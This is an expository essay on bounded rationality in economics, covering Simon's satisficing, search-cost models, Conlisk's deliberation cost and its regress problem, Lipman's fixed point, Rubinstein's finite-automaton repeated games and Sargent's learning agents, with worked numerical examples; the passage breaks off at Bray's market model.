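# Bounded rationality in economics: Conlisk, Rubinstein, Sargent and rational inattention

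## Is bounded rationality just optimisation with search costs?

Bounded rationality is decision making limited by what a person can know, remember and compute. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 as shorthand for his proposal to replace the ideally rational decision maker of economic theory with a more realistic one. Economists call the ideal figure economic man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry describes him as having complete information about his options, foreseeing the consequences of each, and being able to solve whatever optimisation problem identifies the best one. Hardly anyone thinks people are really like this. The dispute is over what follows, particularly whether Simon had a new theory of choice or only the old theory with one more cost in it.

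In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (1998) reduces the standard account to three questions that a rational person answers before acting: what is feasible, what is desirable, and which feasible option is most desirable. This account cannot rule out any single decision, since an observer can always suppose that the person liked the chosen option most. It constrains choices only with the further assumption that people's preferences do not depend on which options are available. Someone who ranks tea above coffee on a menu of two drinks must then do the same on a menu of ten.

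### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that optimisation demands too much knowledge and calculation. A person has to assign a definite value to every possible outcome, rank them all, and know which outcomes each action might bring and usually how likely they are. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do this, or could do it, in choices of any complexity. In chess, for example, he estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. When he tried two such positions himself, looking only for a clearly good move rather than the best one, he examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

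Simon's replacement first reduces the values of outcomes to two, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. The decision-maker examines options in turn and takes the first that meets this level, a rule Simon later named satisficing. For example, someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much, without considering whether a better one would have come the next week. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a long run of poor offers eventually lowers the seller's standard to a price that buyers will pay.

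### The as-if argument

One way to treat satisficing as maximisation is to ignore the procedure and look only at the choices. The as-if argument holds that people need not calculate an optimum so long as they behave as though they did. Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953. He judged a theory's assumptions by whether the theory "yields sufficiently accurate predictions" (quoted in Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, *Satisficing*, 2022). Rubinstein gives the example of a shopper who always spends a fixed fraction α of her income on one good and the rest on another. She may be following a rule of thumb she learned from her mother, but her purchases are exactly those of someone who maximises the utility function x₁^α · x₂^(1−α). An economist can therefore predict her purchases just as well by treating her as a maximiser.

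Rubinstein gives a precise condition for when a person's choices can be described as optimisation. Her choices are consistent if, whenever she picks something from a long list and it is still there when the list gets shorter, she picks it again. Formally, if C(A) is the option she picks from a set A, then C(A₁) = C(A₂) whenever A₁ is a subset of A₂ that contains C(A₂). Her choices meet this condition exactly when there is some fixed ranking from which she always takes the top-ranked option available.

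Maximising from a fixed ranking obviously gives consistent choices. For the converse, say that a beats b if she picks a when only a and b are on offer, and suppose that a beats b and b beats c. When all three are on offer, she cannot pick b, because consistency would then require her to pick b over a, and she cannot pick c, because she would then have to pick c over b. So she picks a, and by consistency she also picks a when only a and c are on offer, which means that a beats c. The ranking therefore has no cycles, and consistency also ensures that her choice from any set beats every other member.

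Satisficing passes, provided that the order of search is fixed. Rubinstein's illustration is an employer who goes through candidates alphabetically and hires the first whose test grade reaches a minimum. Say that Adams scored 62, Baker 81 and Clark 95, and that the minimum is 75. The employer hires Baker from the full list, hires Baker again if Adams or Clark withdraws, and hires Clark if Baker withdraws. This works in general because the first satisfactory name on a long list is also the first satisfactory name on any shorter list that still contains it. (If nobody reaches the minimum, the employer needs a fallback that is itself consistent, such as taking the last name.)

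The employer's choices match those of a maximiser who likes Baker best, Clark next and Adams least. But Baker ranks above Clark only because B comes before C. Clark is the better candidate by the employer's own test, and sorting the files in reverse would reverse the apparent preference. The as-if description therefore predicts the hires correctly but misrepresents what the employer wants, which matters a good deal if an economist uses the ranking to judge whether the employer is well off.

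The result is also fragile. Suppose the employer reads lists of one or two names from A to Z, and longer lists from Z to A. From the full list she hires Clark. If Adams withdraws, she reads the two remaining names from the top and hires Baker, although Clark is still available. No fixed ranking can produce both choices, yet her behaviour is not bizarre and her standard of what is satisfactory never changed. Rubinstein concedes that the satisficing result gives the as-if position some support, but says that other plausible procedures with the same property are hard to find.

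Actual choices fail the condition too. Rubinstein describes an experiment by Huber, Payne and Puto in which people chose among holidays made up of days in Paris and days in London. One package had seven days in Paris and four in London, and another had four in Paris and seven in London. Adding a third package that nobody wanted changed which of the two they tended to choose. When the third had six days in Paris and three in London, it pushed people towards the Paris-heavy holiday, which had more days in both cities. When it had three in Paris and six in London, it pushed them towards the London-heavy one for the same reason.

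In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) made the same complaint more broadly. He said that market data seldom discriminate between theories of choice, because many decision rules imply the same aggregate facts. Demand falls as price rises even among quite irrational buyers, because a higher price changes what they can afford. But economists can also watch people decide, and in experiments with even slightly complicated gambles, people do not behave as if they had done the calculation.

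### Search as a cost

A more ambitious way to fit satisficing into optimisation is to explain why people stop at "good enough". Perhaps looking further costs more than it is worth, so stopping is optimal. The Chicago economist George Stigler modelled this kind of search in *The Economics of Information* (1961). He started from the fact that identical goods sell at different prices. In February 1959, for example, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet. Visiting sellers to find a low price takes time, and each further visit lowers the expected best price by less than the one before. It is optimal to search until the cost of one more quote equals the expected saving from it.

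Suppose prices are spread evenly between 100 and 200, and each quote costs 4. With n quotes, the expected lowest price is 100 + 100/(n + 1).

| Quotes | Expected lowest price | Cost of quotes | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150.0 | 4 | 154.0 |
| 2 | 133.3 | 8 | 141.3 |
| 3 | 125.0 | 12 | 137.0 |
| 4 | 120.0 | 16 | 136.0 |
| 5 | 116.7 | 20 | 136.7 |

The buyer collects four quotes, because the fourth saves 5 on average, which is more than a quote costs, and a fifth would save only 3.3. The buyer then pays 120 on average for the good, or 136 including the cost of the quotes.

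This buyer wastes money by fixing the number of quotes in advance, since visiting three more sellers makes no sense if the first asks 101. In 1970 the economists John McCall and Dale Mortensen worked out the sequential version, in which the buyer decides after each quote whether to continue. The best plan is to set a reservation price r and accept the first quote at or below it. At r the buyer is indifferent between buying and getting another quote. The next quote falls below r with probability (r − 100)/100, and the average saving when it does is (r − 100)/2, so the expected saving from another quote is (r − 100)²/200. Setting this equal to the cost of 4 gives r − 100 = √800, or r ≈ 128.3.

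A buyer who follows this rule needs about 3.5 quotes on average, at a cost of 14.1, and pays an average price of 114.1. The total is again 128.3, nearly 8 less than under the best fixed plan. (The sum assumes that she never runs out of sellers.)

To an observer, a buyer who searches sequentially looks like a satisficer, because she considers options in turn and takes the first offer that meets her threshold. Simon assumed this threshold, whereas search theorists derive it. If their derivation is sound, satisficing is a form of optimisation under search costs.

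### What the buyer has to know

Simon had already worked out the house seller's optimal acceptance price in the appendix to his 1955 paper. On any day, it equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and setting the best acceptance prices from the next day on. He noted that finding this price requires "virtually complete information" about the distribution of offers in every later period. A seller without that information will start high, watch the offers, and adjust. Simon thought this "more bumbling kind of rationality" was what people could actually manage.

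In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Stigler had poured search theory "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". The new models treat the cost of information as a feature of the buyer's surroundings, like the price of petrol, and assume that she has unlimited powers of calculation. They therefore "magnify and multiply" the computing she has to do, since she must now also work out the costs and benefits of finding things out. Simon did allow that an aspiration level that keeps adapting might settle at the optimal one in the long run.

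The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2004), in *Striking a Blow for Sanity in Theories of Rationality*, sharpened this into a general objection to what he calls optimisation under constraints. To stop searching at the right moment, a person must foresee the benefits and costs of searching further, which requires a new kind of omniscience. He imagines engineers building a robot to catch a high ball. The first robot measures distance, speed, angle, wind and spin to compute the landing point, but the ball lands before it moves. Some of the engineers object that time is short and derive the best use of limited measurements. Their formula is more complex than the first, and the robot stands still even longer. By Gigerenzer's account, Simon once said, with a mixture of humour and anger, that he had considered suing people who used his term "bounded rationality" for such models.

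The price example shows how much the buyer's search depends on knowing the range of prices. Suppose she believes that prices run from 100 to 200 when they really run from 130 to 230. Her threshold of 128.3 is then below every price, so she never buys. (The right threshold would be 158.3.) Simon's satisficer, who lowers her standard after each disappointment, eventually does buy. Stigler recognised this difficulty and wrote that a buyer in a wholly new market has "no idea of the rational amount of search". He assumed that she would estimate the spread of prices as she searched, and left that problem to others.

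In this example, the calculation matters less than the knowledge. A buyer who guesses an aspiration level of 120 or 140 can expect to spend 130 in total, only 1.7 more than the optimum, and any level between about 114 and 158 beats the best fixed plan of four quotes. So a person who buys the same sort of thing repeatedly could plausibly get close to the optimum by trial and error, without solving an equation, which is roughly what a defender of the as-if argument needs. The defence is much weaker for someone who sells one house in a lifetime and so can't learn by trial and error.

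Artinger and colleagues draw roughly this distinction after surveying six decades of work on satisficing. When the options, possible outcomes and probabilities are all known, satisficing usually does worse than optimising. When people cannot list what might happen or compute the best option, it can do better than elaborate models. The reduction of satisficing to search costs therefore applies to situations of known risk. Rubinstein questions whether it is needed even there. Economists take the α in a shopper's utility function as given, and he sees no reason why they could not do the same with a person's aspiration level.

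### Does the model predict how people search?

A good answer to Rubinstein is that deriving the threshold allows predictions that assuming it does not. If the buyer in the example wants ten identical units instead of one, her reservation price should fall from 128.3 to 108.9, and her best fixed sample should rise from four quotes to fifteen. If a quote costs 16 instead of 4, the reservation price rises to 156.6 and the best sample falls to two. Stigler drew similar conclusions about whole markets. He argued that people search more for goods that take a large share of their spending, and that tourists pay more than residents because they haven't learned which sellers are cheap. Simon's account covers part of this, since he suggested that aspirations might respond to the cost of finding things out. But it gives no figures and does little to explain why buying ten units should make anyone pickier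 about the price of each.

There is less direct evidence on how people search than there is theory. *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2012) uses the browsing records of a large panel of American internet users who bought books online in 2002 and 2004. A buyer with a fixed reservation price returns to a shop she has left only if she has run out of shops. In 24% of purchases, the buyer had visited two or more shops in the preceding week. Of these buyers, 35% went back to an earlier shop, and only 55% of those who went back had tried every shop they were known to use. The other 45% broke the rule, but they account for about 4% of all purchases, because three-quarters of purchases involved a single shop and fit either model.

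Their other test, which is more informative, checks whether the people who keep looking are those who met a bad price first, as sequential search predicts. The researchers compared Amazon with Barnes & Noble. The first shop had the lower or equal price 64% of the time when buyers stopped there and 62% of the time when they went on to the other, a difference well within chance (p = 0.55). The predicted pattern also did not appear when they looked only at books whose prices differed by more than a quarter, or when they compared each price with the same shop's usual price for the same book. De los Santos and colleagues concluded that the fixed-sample model describes these buyers better. However, they had to fill in many unobserved prices from other people's recent purchases, and Amazon so dominated the market that loyalty may have outweighed price.

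If the finding holds, it is a problem for both optimising and satisficing accounts. A fixed sample makes sense when quotes come back slowly, as with builders' tenders. On the web, where a shopper can stop after any page, it is the inferior plan, so the optimising model that fits better describes a plan that a thorough optimiser would not use. A habit of looking at two shops before buying would produce the same pattern. Satisficing on price does no better, because a buyer with an aspiration level should also stop when the first price is good and go on when it is bad.

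Laboratory work, which De los Santos and colleagues summarise, gives more support to thresholds. Schotter and Braunstein found in 1981 that subjects searched roughly as the sequential model predicts, but too little. Kogut found in 1990 that about a third of the time people accepted offers they had earlier passed over, contrary to the optimal rule. In 2011 Brown, Flinn and Schotter observed that the lowest wage their subjects would accept fell as the search went on. The standard sequential model does not allow for that decline, but it fits Simon's 1955 description of aspirations falling as satisfactory options prove hard to find.

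All these search models leave out the cost of thinking. In the example, the buyer pays 4 for a quote but works out 128.3 for free. The economist John Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, calls this missing cost deliberation cost. If the model includes it, the buyer must also decide how much thought the purchase deserves, and that decision takes thought as well.

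## Can a person optimise how much to think?

Conlisk gives four reasons for putting bounded rationality into economic models. First, experimenters have found a great many reasoning errors, most of them systematic. He adds that economists teach that people act as if perfectly rational, yet correct many reasoning errors in their own students' work. Second, models with limited reasoners have successfully described behaviour that standard theory does not cover. Third, the usual defences of perfect rationality are weak. Fourth, thought is scarce, so economists should count deliberation cost like any other cost.

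Conlisk accepts the as-if argument as a conditional one. People sometimes act as if they had optimised and sometimes do not, and when they do not, the argument is a reason to study bounded rationality. Defenders of the as-if argument cite an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered the laws of physics. Conlisk asks instead about a beginner taking a first shot in poor light, on a warped and moving table, while friends and relatives guide the cue. Like the beginner, a young person planning a lifetime of saving has had no practice.

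Another defence of the optimisation assumption is that competition eliminates anyone who fails to optimise. Conlisk replies that this happens in some models of competition and not in others. If thinking takes a lot of time and effort, a firm that uses a simple rule of thumb may outlast one that works everything out. The argument is weaker still for individuals, because wasteful shoppers live less well but seldom die as a result, whereas firms fail for lack of profit.

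Conlisk responds to the argument that people will not pass up gains an economist can see, just as nobody leaves a $20 note lying on the pavement. He supposes that the note is hidden in one of several hundred cracks, and that finding the right one means reasoning through a complicated set of clues. Many people would sensibly walk on, and an economist who ignored the effort of reasoning would wrongly conclude that they had passed up a gain.

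### Adding the cost of thought

Conlisk starts with an ordinary decision problem, P, in which a person chooses X to make a payoff Π(X) as large as possible. The best choice is X*. She has all the information she needs to compute it, unlike Stigler's buyer, who has to go out and collect prices. But the computation is long. If she puts in effort T, at a cost of C per unit, she arrives at the decision

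X(T) = G(T, X*, X₀, u).

Here X₀ is a rule-of-thumb decision that she can reach without deliberating, and u is a random disturbance, included because a person who knew where her thinking would lead would already have the answer. Conlisk calls G a deliberation technology, by analogy with the production technology that turns a firm's inputs into output. He suggests that with no effort she stays at X₀, that more effort reduces the expected squared distance between her decision and X*, and that unlimited effort takes her to X*.

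The augmented problem, F(P), is to choose T to maximise E{Π[X(T)]} − CT, the expected payoff less the cost of thinking. If C is zero, she thinks without limit and reaches X*, and if C is very high, she keeps to her rule of thumb. In between, her decision mixes habit, reasoning and luck. Conlisk grants that G does not look much like human cognition, but the same is true of an economist's production function and a factory floor.

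The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt described the solution in 1964 and called it optimal imperfection. The person should deliberate until the expected gain from a little more thought equals its cost. She still falls well short of economic man, because she usually gets X wrong even though she gets T right.

Conlisk sorts models by which problem the person faces and whether she optimises or follows some adaptive rule.

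| | She optimises | She follows an adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Problem P | 1. Standard theory, by far the largest group | 2. Most models of bounded rationality, including satisficing |
| Problem F(P) | 3. Optimal imperfection, with very few models | 4. Adjusting the amount of thought by experience, with fewer still |

He traces the first full model of deliberation cost to 1975 work by Roy Radner and Michael Rothschild. Their decision-maker has several activities to plan and too little time for all of them, so time spent thinking about one makes the others go less well.

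### Costly thought and costly information

The second row of the table is nearly empty, although economists have written a great deal about the cost of information. Conlisk finds this curious because the cost of thinking is so similar. A decision requires both gathering facts and thinking about them, and T in his model works much like sample size in statistics. An observer would also find the two costs hard to tell apart. Conlisk once walked into a lamp post while watching a bird, and his family called it a dumb move. He says that among economists he could have claimed that the expected pleasure of bird-watching exceeded the expected pain of a collision, given the distribution of lamp posts.

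Theorists tend to redescribe poor reasoning as poor information. One of Conlisk's examples is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If they play a known number of rounds, perfectly rational players betray each other in the last one. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Real players often cooperate anyway. In 1982 David Kreps and three co-authors explained this by assuming that both players are perfectly rational but one suspects that the other might not be. Conlisk calls the idea clever but wonders whether it is strained. He imagines a history in which economists began by assuming that people have limited reasoning and perfect information, and supervisors scolded any student whose model assumed that people lacked information.

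The preference may be partly an accident of this sort, but it also has a technical reason. An economist can add the cost of information to a problem and assume that the person solves the enlarged problem without effort. This doesn't work for the cost of thought, because solving the enlarged problem takes more thought, whose cost is not yet included. Adding that cost gives a third problem, F²(P), which also takes thought to solve. The sequence P, F(P), F²(P) and so on has no obvious end, which is known as the regress problem. The economist Miles Kimball suggests in *Cognitive Economics* that without this problem, a substantial share of applied theory papers might include decision costs.

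### Where the regress starts

Suppose a person loses the square of the error in her decision, plus 4 for each unit of effort, and that T units of effort reduce the expected squared error to 100/(1 + T).

| Effort | Expected squared error | Cost of effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 4 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 12 | 37.0 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 16 | 36.0 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 20 | 36.7 |
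| 9 | 10.0 | 36 | 46.0 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 96 | 100.0 |

The best effort T is 4, which gives a total loss of 36, compared with 100 if she uses the rule of thumb with no further effort. The 100 in the formula is the square of the distance between the rule of thumb and the right answer. If that distance is d, the best effort is d/2 − 1 (or none, if d is 2 or less), so she has to know d before she can choose T. But someone who knows that her rule of thumb is off by exactly 10 needs only the direction of the error to work out the right answer. If she doesn't know d, she has to estimate it, and then she must decide how much effort to put into the estimate.

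The table also suggests why this may not matter much. Efforts of 3 and 5 raise the loss only to about 37, and any effort between 0 and 24 gives a lower loss than the rule of thumb. A person whose first guess is 3 can reduce her loss by at most 1 by improving the guess. That gain is worth only a quarter of a unit of effort, so she should spend hardly any effort on improving it.

This defence of stopping early works only if the person's first guess of d is roughly right. Suppose she thinks d is 10 and so stops at an effort of 4. If d is really 50, she loses 516, while the best effort of 24 would have reduced her loss to 196. If d is really 2, she loses 16.8, but would have lost only 4 by not thinking at all, which is the best choice in that case. She cannot tell whether she is on the flat part of the curve without some idea of d.

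The benefits of thought must also arrive gradually. Suppose instead that effort achieves nothing until it reaches 6 and then yields the exact answer, as the search for a proof might. The loss is 24 if the person stops at 6 but 120 if they stop at 5, which is worse than not thinking at all.

Conlisk cites George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, who showed in 1985 that mistakes can noticeably change market outcomes even when each person loses very little from them. Near the best decision, the loss to the individual grows with the square of the error, while the effect on the market grows in proportion to the error. Someone who stops at 3 instead of 4 loses only 3% more, but her typical error is 12% larger. Much of this error cancels out across the market if people err in different directions, but not if they all err the same way, perhaps because they are all slow to respond to the same change.

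### Does the sequence settle down?

The statistician Leonard Savage considered treating calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but suspected in 1954 that this "leads to fruitless and endless regression". He returned to the difficulty in 1967, noting that by the usual theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π ought to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking "or would that entail paradox?" The economist Leif Johansen answered in 1977 that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds." People surely do this, but it leaves open which point is sensible. Lin (2014) describes the regress problem as the problem of explaining what would make it rational to stop. Conlisk found only three papers that discussed the problem in any detail, one by Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser,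 one by Holly Smith and one by Barton Lipman.

An infinite regress can be harmless. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, points out that game theorists often assume, without trouble, that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on for ever. He calls a regress of decisions harmless if, from some level upwards, every level recommends the same thing. He and Walliser built a model in 1988 to test whether optimisation meets this condition, and the 2000 paper includes a simplified version.

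In the simplified version, a firm chooses its output according to the wage. The best output is 10 when wages are low and 6 when they are high. The firm has to pay programmers to work this out, and Mongin assumes that a rule with more distinct decisions costs more to run. Once the firm counts that cost, its two-part rule is no longer the best. When wages are low, "always produce 10" gives the same output more cheaply, and when they are high, so does "always produce 6". But choosing between these simple rules according to the wage is itself a two-part rule with its own cost, so the same problem arises at the next level. Unless the best output is the same at every wage, the best rule at one level is never the best at the next. Mongin concludes that in some circumstances it is positively irrational to optimise.

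The example is less damaging than this suggests. If all the simple rules cost the same, the firm still produces 10 or 6 at every level, as it did at first, and only the procedure fails to settle. Mongin also concedes that the regress would be completely different if the wage did not affect costs at every level. He has shown that the sequence can go on for ever, which is much weaker than showing that it must.

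### Lipman's fixed point

Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gave a more hopeful answer. In one of his examples, a person chooses between $100 for certain and a prize that is worth $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. She has all the facts but doesn't know what they imply. Lipman treats this as uncertainty about the state of the world, even though one of the states she considers possible is logically impossible. He models calculation as ruling out such impossible states.

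If a person can calculate, calculating is one of her options. But she may not know how long it will take or whether her calculator can manage it, and this uncertainty creates new options, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each round of the regress adds options and then uncertainty about them. Lipman asks whether there is a complete list, one that already contains every way of reducing her uncertainty about the options on it. Such a list is a fixed point, because another round would add nothing.

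Going through rounds one, two, three and so on is generally not enough, because at each round she can investigate only the levels below. For example, she might plan to do one calculation about the first level, then one about the second, and so on without end. No finite round includes this plan, but it becomes possible once all the rounds are combined. The combined list is therefore still incomplete, and the construction has to continue from there, using transfinite ordinals to number the steps that come after an infinite sequence. Lipman proves that the construction reaches a fixed point if it continues far enough, provided there is a limit on how many aspects of her uncertainty a single calculation can reveal. Without that limit, no fixed point exists.

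Lipman argues that at the fixed point the person must choose whichever option she perceives as best, because nothing else could explain her choice. An economist may therefore assume "without loss of generality" that she uses the optimal procedure. The economist, not the person, works through the levels to describe her problem completely.

This answers the objection that optimal deliberation is incoherent, but it does very little to predict how much anyone will deliberate. Lipman acknowledges that his proof does not show how to construct the complete list, and that he takes the person's perceptions as given. In the numerical example, someone who wrongly thinks the problem deserves an effort of 15 will lose 66 instead of 36, yet still counts as choosing optimally. Much therefore depends on where perceptions come from. Lipman observes that a player with 45,000 strategies will probably notice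 if the second on the list is always better than the first, but may well miss it if the better one is in row 20,000. Even at the fixed point, no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself.

### Judging each level separately

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that the higher the hierarchy goes, the less it resembles any problem a limited person faces. He also objects to Jon Elster's proposal to stop at some level and satisfice there. Someone who satisfices needs an aspiration level and an order of search, and people often deliberate about both, so the regress continues.

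Thorstad proposes treating the levels as separate problems. The first might be how much to save for retirement, the second how to make that decision, and the third how to choose a way of making it. Each has its own best answer, and nobody needs a single solution to all of them. People probably face only the first few problems, since they cannot respond to considerations at higher levels. Even if they did face a problem at the twelfth level, the best response might well be to do nothing about it.

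Assessments can also differ between the levels. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Thorstad holds that their belief and the reasoning behind it are both faulty, but that they may have been right to trust a quick answer, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort.

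This is a good account of what it means to think the right amount. An effort of 4 is correct in the numerical example whether or not anyone can work that out, just as a chess position has a best move even if no player finds it. But the account doesn't help a person decide how long to think, or help an economist predict how long she will.

### Practice and routine

Conlisk advises economists to study only P and F(P), at least at first. He finds F²(P) "overly convoluted" as a description of anyone's behaviour. Kimball says that working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always strictly harder than making the decision itself. Conlisk sees this difficulty too, and asks why a person who cannot solve P should be able to solve F(P).

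His best answer is that she may not have to solve it. If she faces similar problems repeatedly, she can adjust her effort after each one and gradually approach the best amount, which moves her from category 4 of his table to category 3. He considers the conditions for this delicate. The problems must stay hard enough to need costly thought each time, the best effort must be the same for all of them, and she must converge on it. Where these conditions fail, he defends optimal imperfection only as a convenient compromise that is still better than leaving out deliberation cost.

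The second condition can be relaxed a little. Suppose a person's rules of thumb are off by 2 for half of her problems and by 14 for the other half. The average squared error is again 100, so the best fixed effort is again 4, with an average loss of 36. If she could recognise the two kinds of problem in advance, she would put no effort into the first and an effort of 6 into the second, and her average loss would be 28. With practice she could find the best fixed effort without knowing how hard any particular problem was, provided she learned afterwards how large her errors were.

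Rubinstein makes a related defence of his own work. In one of his models, shoppers can sort prices into only two or three classes, yet they calculate without error where to divide them. He sees this "tension" between limited knowledge and unlimited power to optimise in many models of bounded rationality. He still thinks it sound to assume error-free calculation when a person faces a routine decision and reviews her rule from time to time. Kimball thinks this way of avoiding the regress breaks the fewest of economists' taboos.

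Rubinstein's defence is attractive because one bout of hard thinking serves many decisions. If a review adds 200 to the total loss but settles the effort for 50 problems, the loss on each rises by 4, from 36 to 40, which is still far below 100. However, the defence doesn't determine how thorough the review should be, so the regress comes up again at each review. A mistake in the review also affects all 50 decisions.

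Kimball prefers to model people as optimising within a "folk theory", a simplified picture of their situation. They then solve an easier problem than the real one, and the economist has to find out what they believe, much as Lipman's economist has to know their perceptions. Kimball also lists models in which people optimise perfectly but receive only limited information, which is the idea behind rational inattention.

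Practice and periodic review both depend on repetition, so they do most for the everyday purchase and least for the lifetime savings plan.

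## What did Rubinstein and Sargent put in place of the perfect optimiser?

Conlisk added the cost of thinking to a person's problem but represented the thinking itself with a formula. Rubinstein wants the model to include the procedure people use to decide. In his best-known example, which he published in 1986 and developed with Dilip Abreu in 1988, people want their plans to be simple as well as profitable. A complicated plan is harder to learn, takes longer to carry out and is more likely to break down.

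### Machines that play the prisoner's dilemma

Two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no last round in view. Each round pays as follows, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates (C) | Other defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect (D) | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both players would defect. When the game continues, fear of later punishment can keep both cooperating. How much they fear it depends on the discount factor δ, the value now of one unit of payoff in the next round. The standard theory rules out very little, because "folk theorems" show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1, the amount each can secure by always defecting.

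Rubinstein has each player choose a machine, or finite automaton. It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule that gives the next state once the other player has acted. He measures the complexity of a plan by the number of states in the machine.

The "grim" plan needs two states. In the first state, the player cooperates as long as the other player does. After any defection, she moves to the second state and defects for ever. If both players use this machine, they always cooperate, and neither gains by defecting if δ is at least 1/3.

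Now suppose that each state lowers its player's payoff, however slightly. When two grim machines play each other, nobody defects, so neither uses its punishing state. Either player could delete that state, always cooperate, and do better, because play would stay the same and the machine would be simpler. An equilibrium is a pair of machines from which neither player gains by changing alone, so two grim machines are no longer an equilibrium. Two machines that always cooperate are not an equilibrium either, because each player would gain by switching to always defecting.

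Cooperation can survive if the players use the punishing state. Suppose each machine starts in that state, so both players defect in the first round. They then move to a cooperative state and stay there, but if one defects, the other's machine returns to the start. The players earn 1 in the first round and 3 in every later one. A player who defects after the first round gets 4 and then 1, instead of 3 and 3, which is worse when 4 + δ < 3 + 3δ, or δ > 1/2. With δ = 0.9, the two rounds are worth 4.9 to a defector and 5.7 to a cooperator. A one-state machine would also earn less if the payoff deduction for each state is small enough, and this pair is then an equilibrium. The players give up some payoff in the first round to keep a threat they would otherwise have discarded. Rubinstein notes that every equilibrium in which both players ever cooperate needs such an introductory phase.

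### Which patterns of play survive

A player who knows the other's machine never needs more states than that machine has, because she can use her own states to track it and play her best action in each. This holds for both players, so in equilibrium their machines have the same number of states.

This rules out many patterns of play. Suppose player 1 cooperates in two rounds, while player 2 cooperates in one of them and defects in the other. Player 2 needs a separate state for each round, but player 1 can use a single state for both because player 2's action shows which round it is. Player 1 could then manage with fewer states than player 2, which cannot happen in equilibrium. Rubinstein compares this to two paratroopers who must jump after counting to 100 and 101 respectively. The second can watch the first instead of counting.

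So whenever one player repeats an action, the other must repeat hers too. Equilibrium play stays either within {(C,C), (D,D)} or within {(C,D), (D,C)}. In the second case, the players might take turns cooperating while the other defects, and average 2 each. Rubinstein likens this to exchanging gifts. Under the folk theorem, patient players can also average 3.5 and 1.5 by alternating (C,C) with (D,C), but no equilibrium of the machine game follows this pattern.

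The result holds even if players care about simplicity only to break ties between equally profitable plans. But it depends on measuring a plan's complexity by counting its states. In 1990 Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram also counted the transitions between states, to represent the effort of monitoring the other player. With that change, the players defect in every round. Rubinstein considers this sensitivity a merit, since different difficulties ought to have different effects. That is reasonable, but predicting whether people will cooperate then requires evidence on what they find difficult, which he does not provide.

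Costly states can also explain cooperation over a known number of rounds, which Kreps and his co-authors had attributed to doubts about the other player's rationality. Rubinstein uses a simpler game of T rounds that ends when either player stops. Each player earns 3 for every round in which both continue. A player who stops alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing, and if both stop, each gets 1. If states cost nothing, both players reason back from the last round and stop in the first round. But stopping in the last round gains a player only 2, and she needs T − 1 extra states to count the rounds. If each state costs at least 2/(T − 1), which is 0.02 for 101 rounds, it is also an equilibrium for both to continue to the end.

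### Choosing the machine

The players carry out their plans with limited machines but choose those machines without effort or error. This is another case of the "tension" that Rubinstein accepts in such models. He admits that their problem is in some ways harder than the usual one, because they must weigh complexity as well as payoff. He does not find this strange, since people often think hard about a plan while allowing for the limits of those who will carry it out, including their own later selves.

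The choice is not very hard for a player who knows the other's machine. For each of its states, she works out the most she can earn from that point on. Her best action maximises her payoff now plus δ times the value of the next state. This is a standard dynamic programme, with only as many values to find as the other machine has states. The choice is much harder if she doesn't know which machine she faces. With ten possible three-state machines, their states can combine in 3¹⁰ ways, or about 59,000.

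In equilibrium she avoids this, because the theory assumes that she knows which machine she faces. Rubinstein lists the assumption that people know the prevailing equilibrium as one of three fundamental obstacles to a theory of bounded rationality. The American macroeconomist Thomas Sargent started from the same assumption.

### People who learn like econometricians

Macroeconomists usually assume rational expectations. In *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* (1993), Sargent splits this assumption into two requirements. People must optimise given their beliefs, and those beliefs must be consistent with one another and with the outcomes their decisions produce. John Muth introduced the consistency requirement in 1961 with a model of a market in which producers decide how much to supply before they know the price. If they expect a high price, they produce more, which pushes the price down.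 The rational expectation is the price that turns out to be right on average when all producers expect it.

Sargent keeps optimisation but drops consistency, because consistency requires people to know things that economists don't. An economist who fits a model with this requirement to data has to estimate probabilities that everyone in the model already knows. Sargent replaces these people with "'artificially intelligent' agents who behave like econometricians", who collect data, make estimates and revise them. He takes their methods from statistics and the artificial intelligence research of the time, including neural networks and genetic algorithms.

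Sargent also hoped that a theory of learning might explain how countries move to a market economy. After 1989, economists could tell Eastern European governments how such an economy works once everyone has adjusted to it, but they had almost no theory of the transition.

### Bray's market

The simplest of the examples in *Adaptation in Artificial Economies*, a chapter of Sargent's book, is a market that Margaret Bray modelled in 1982:

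price = a + b × expected price + random shock.

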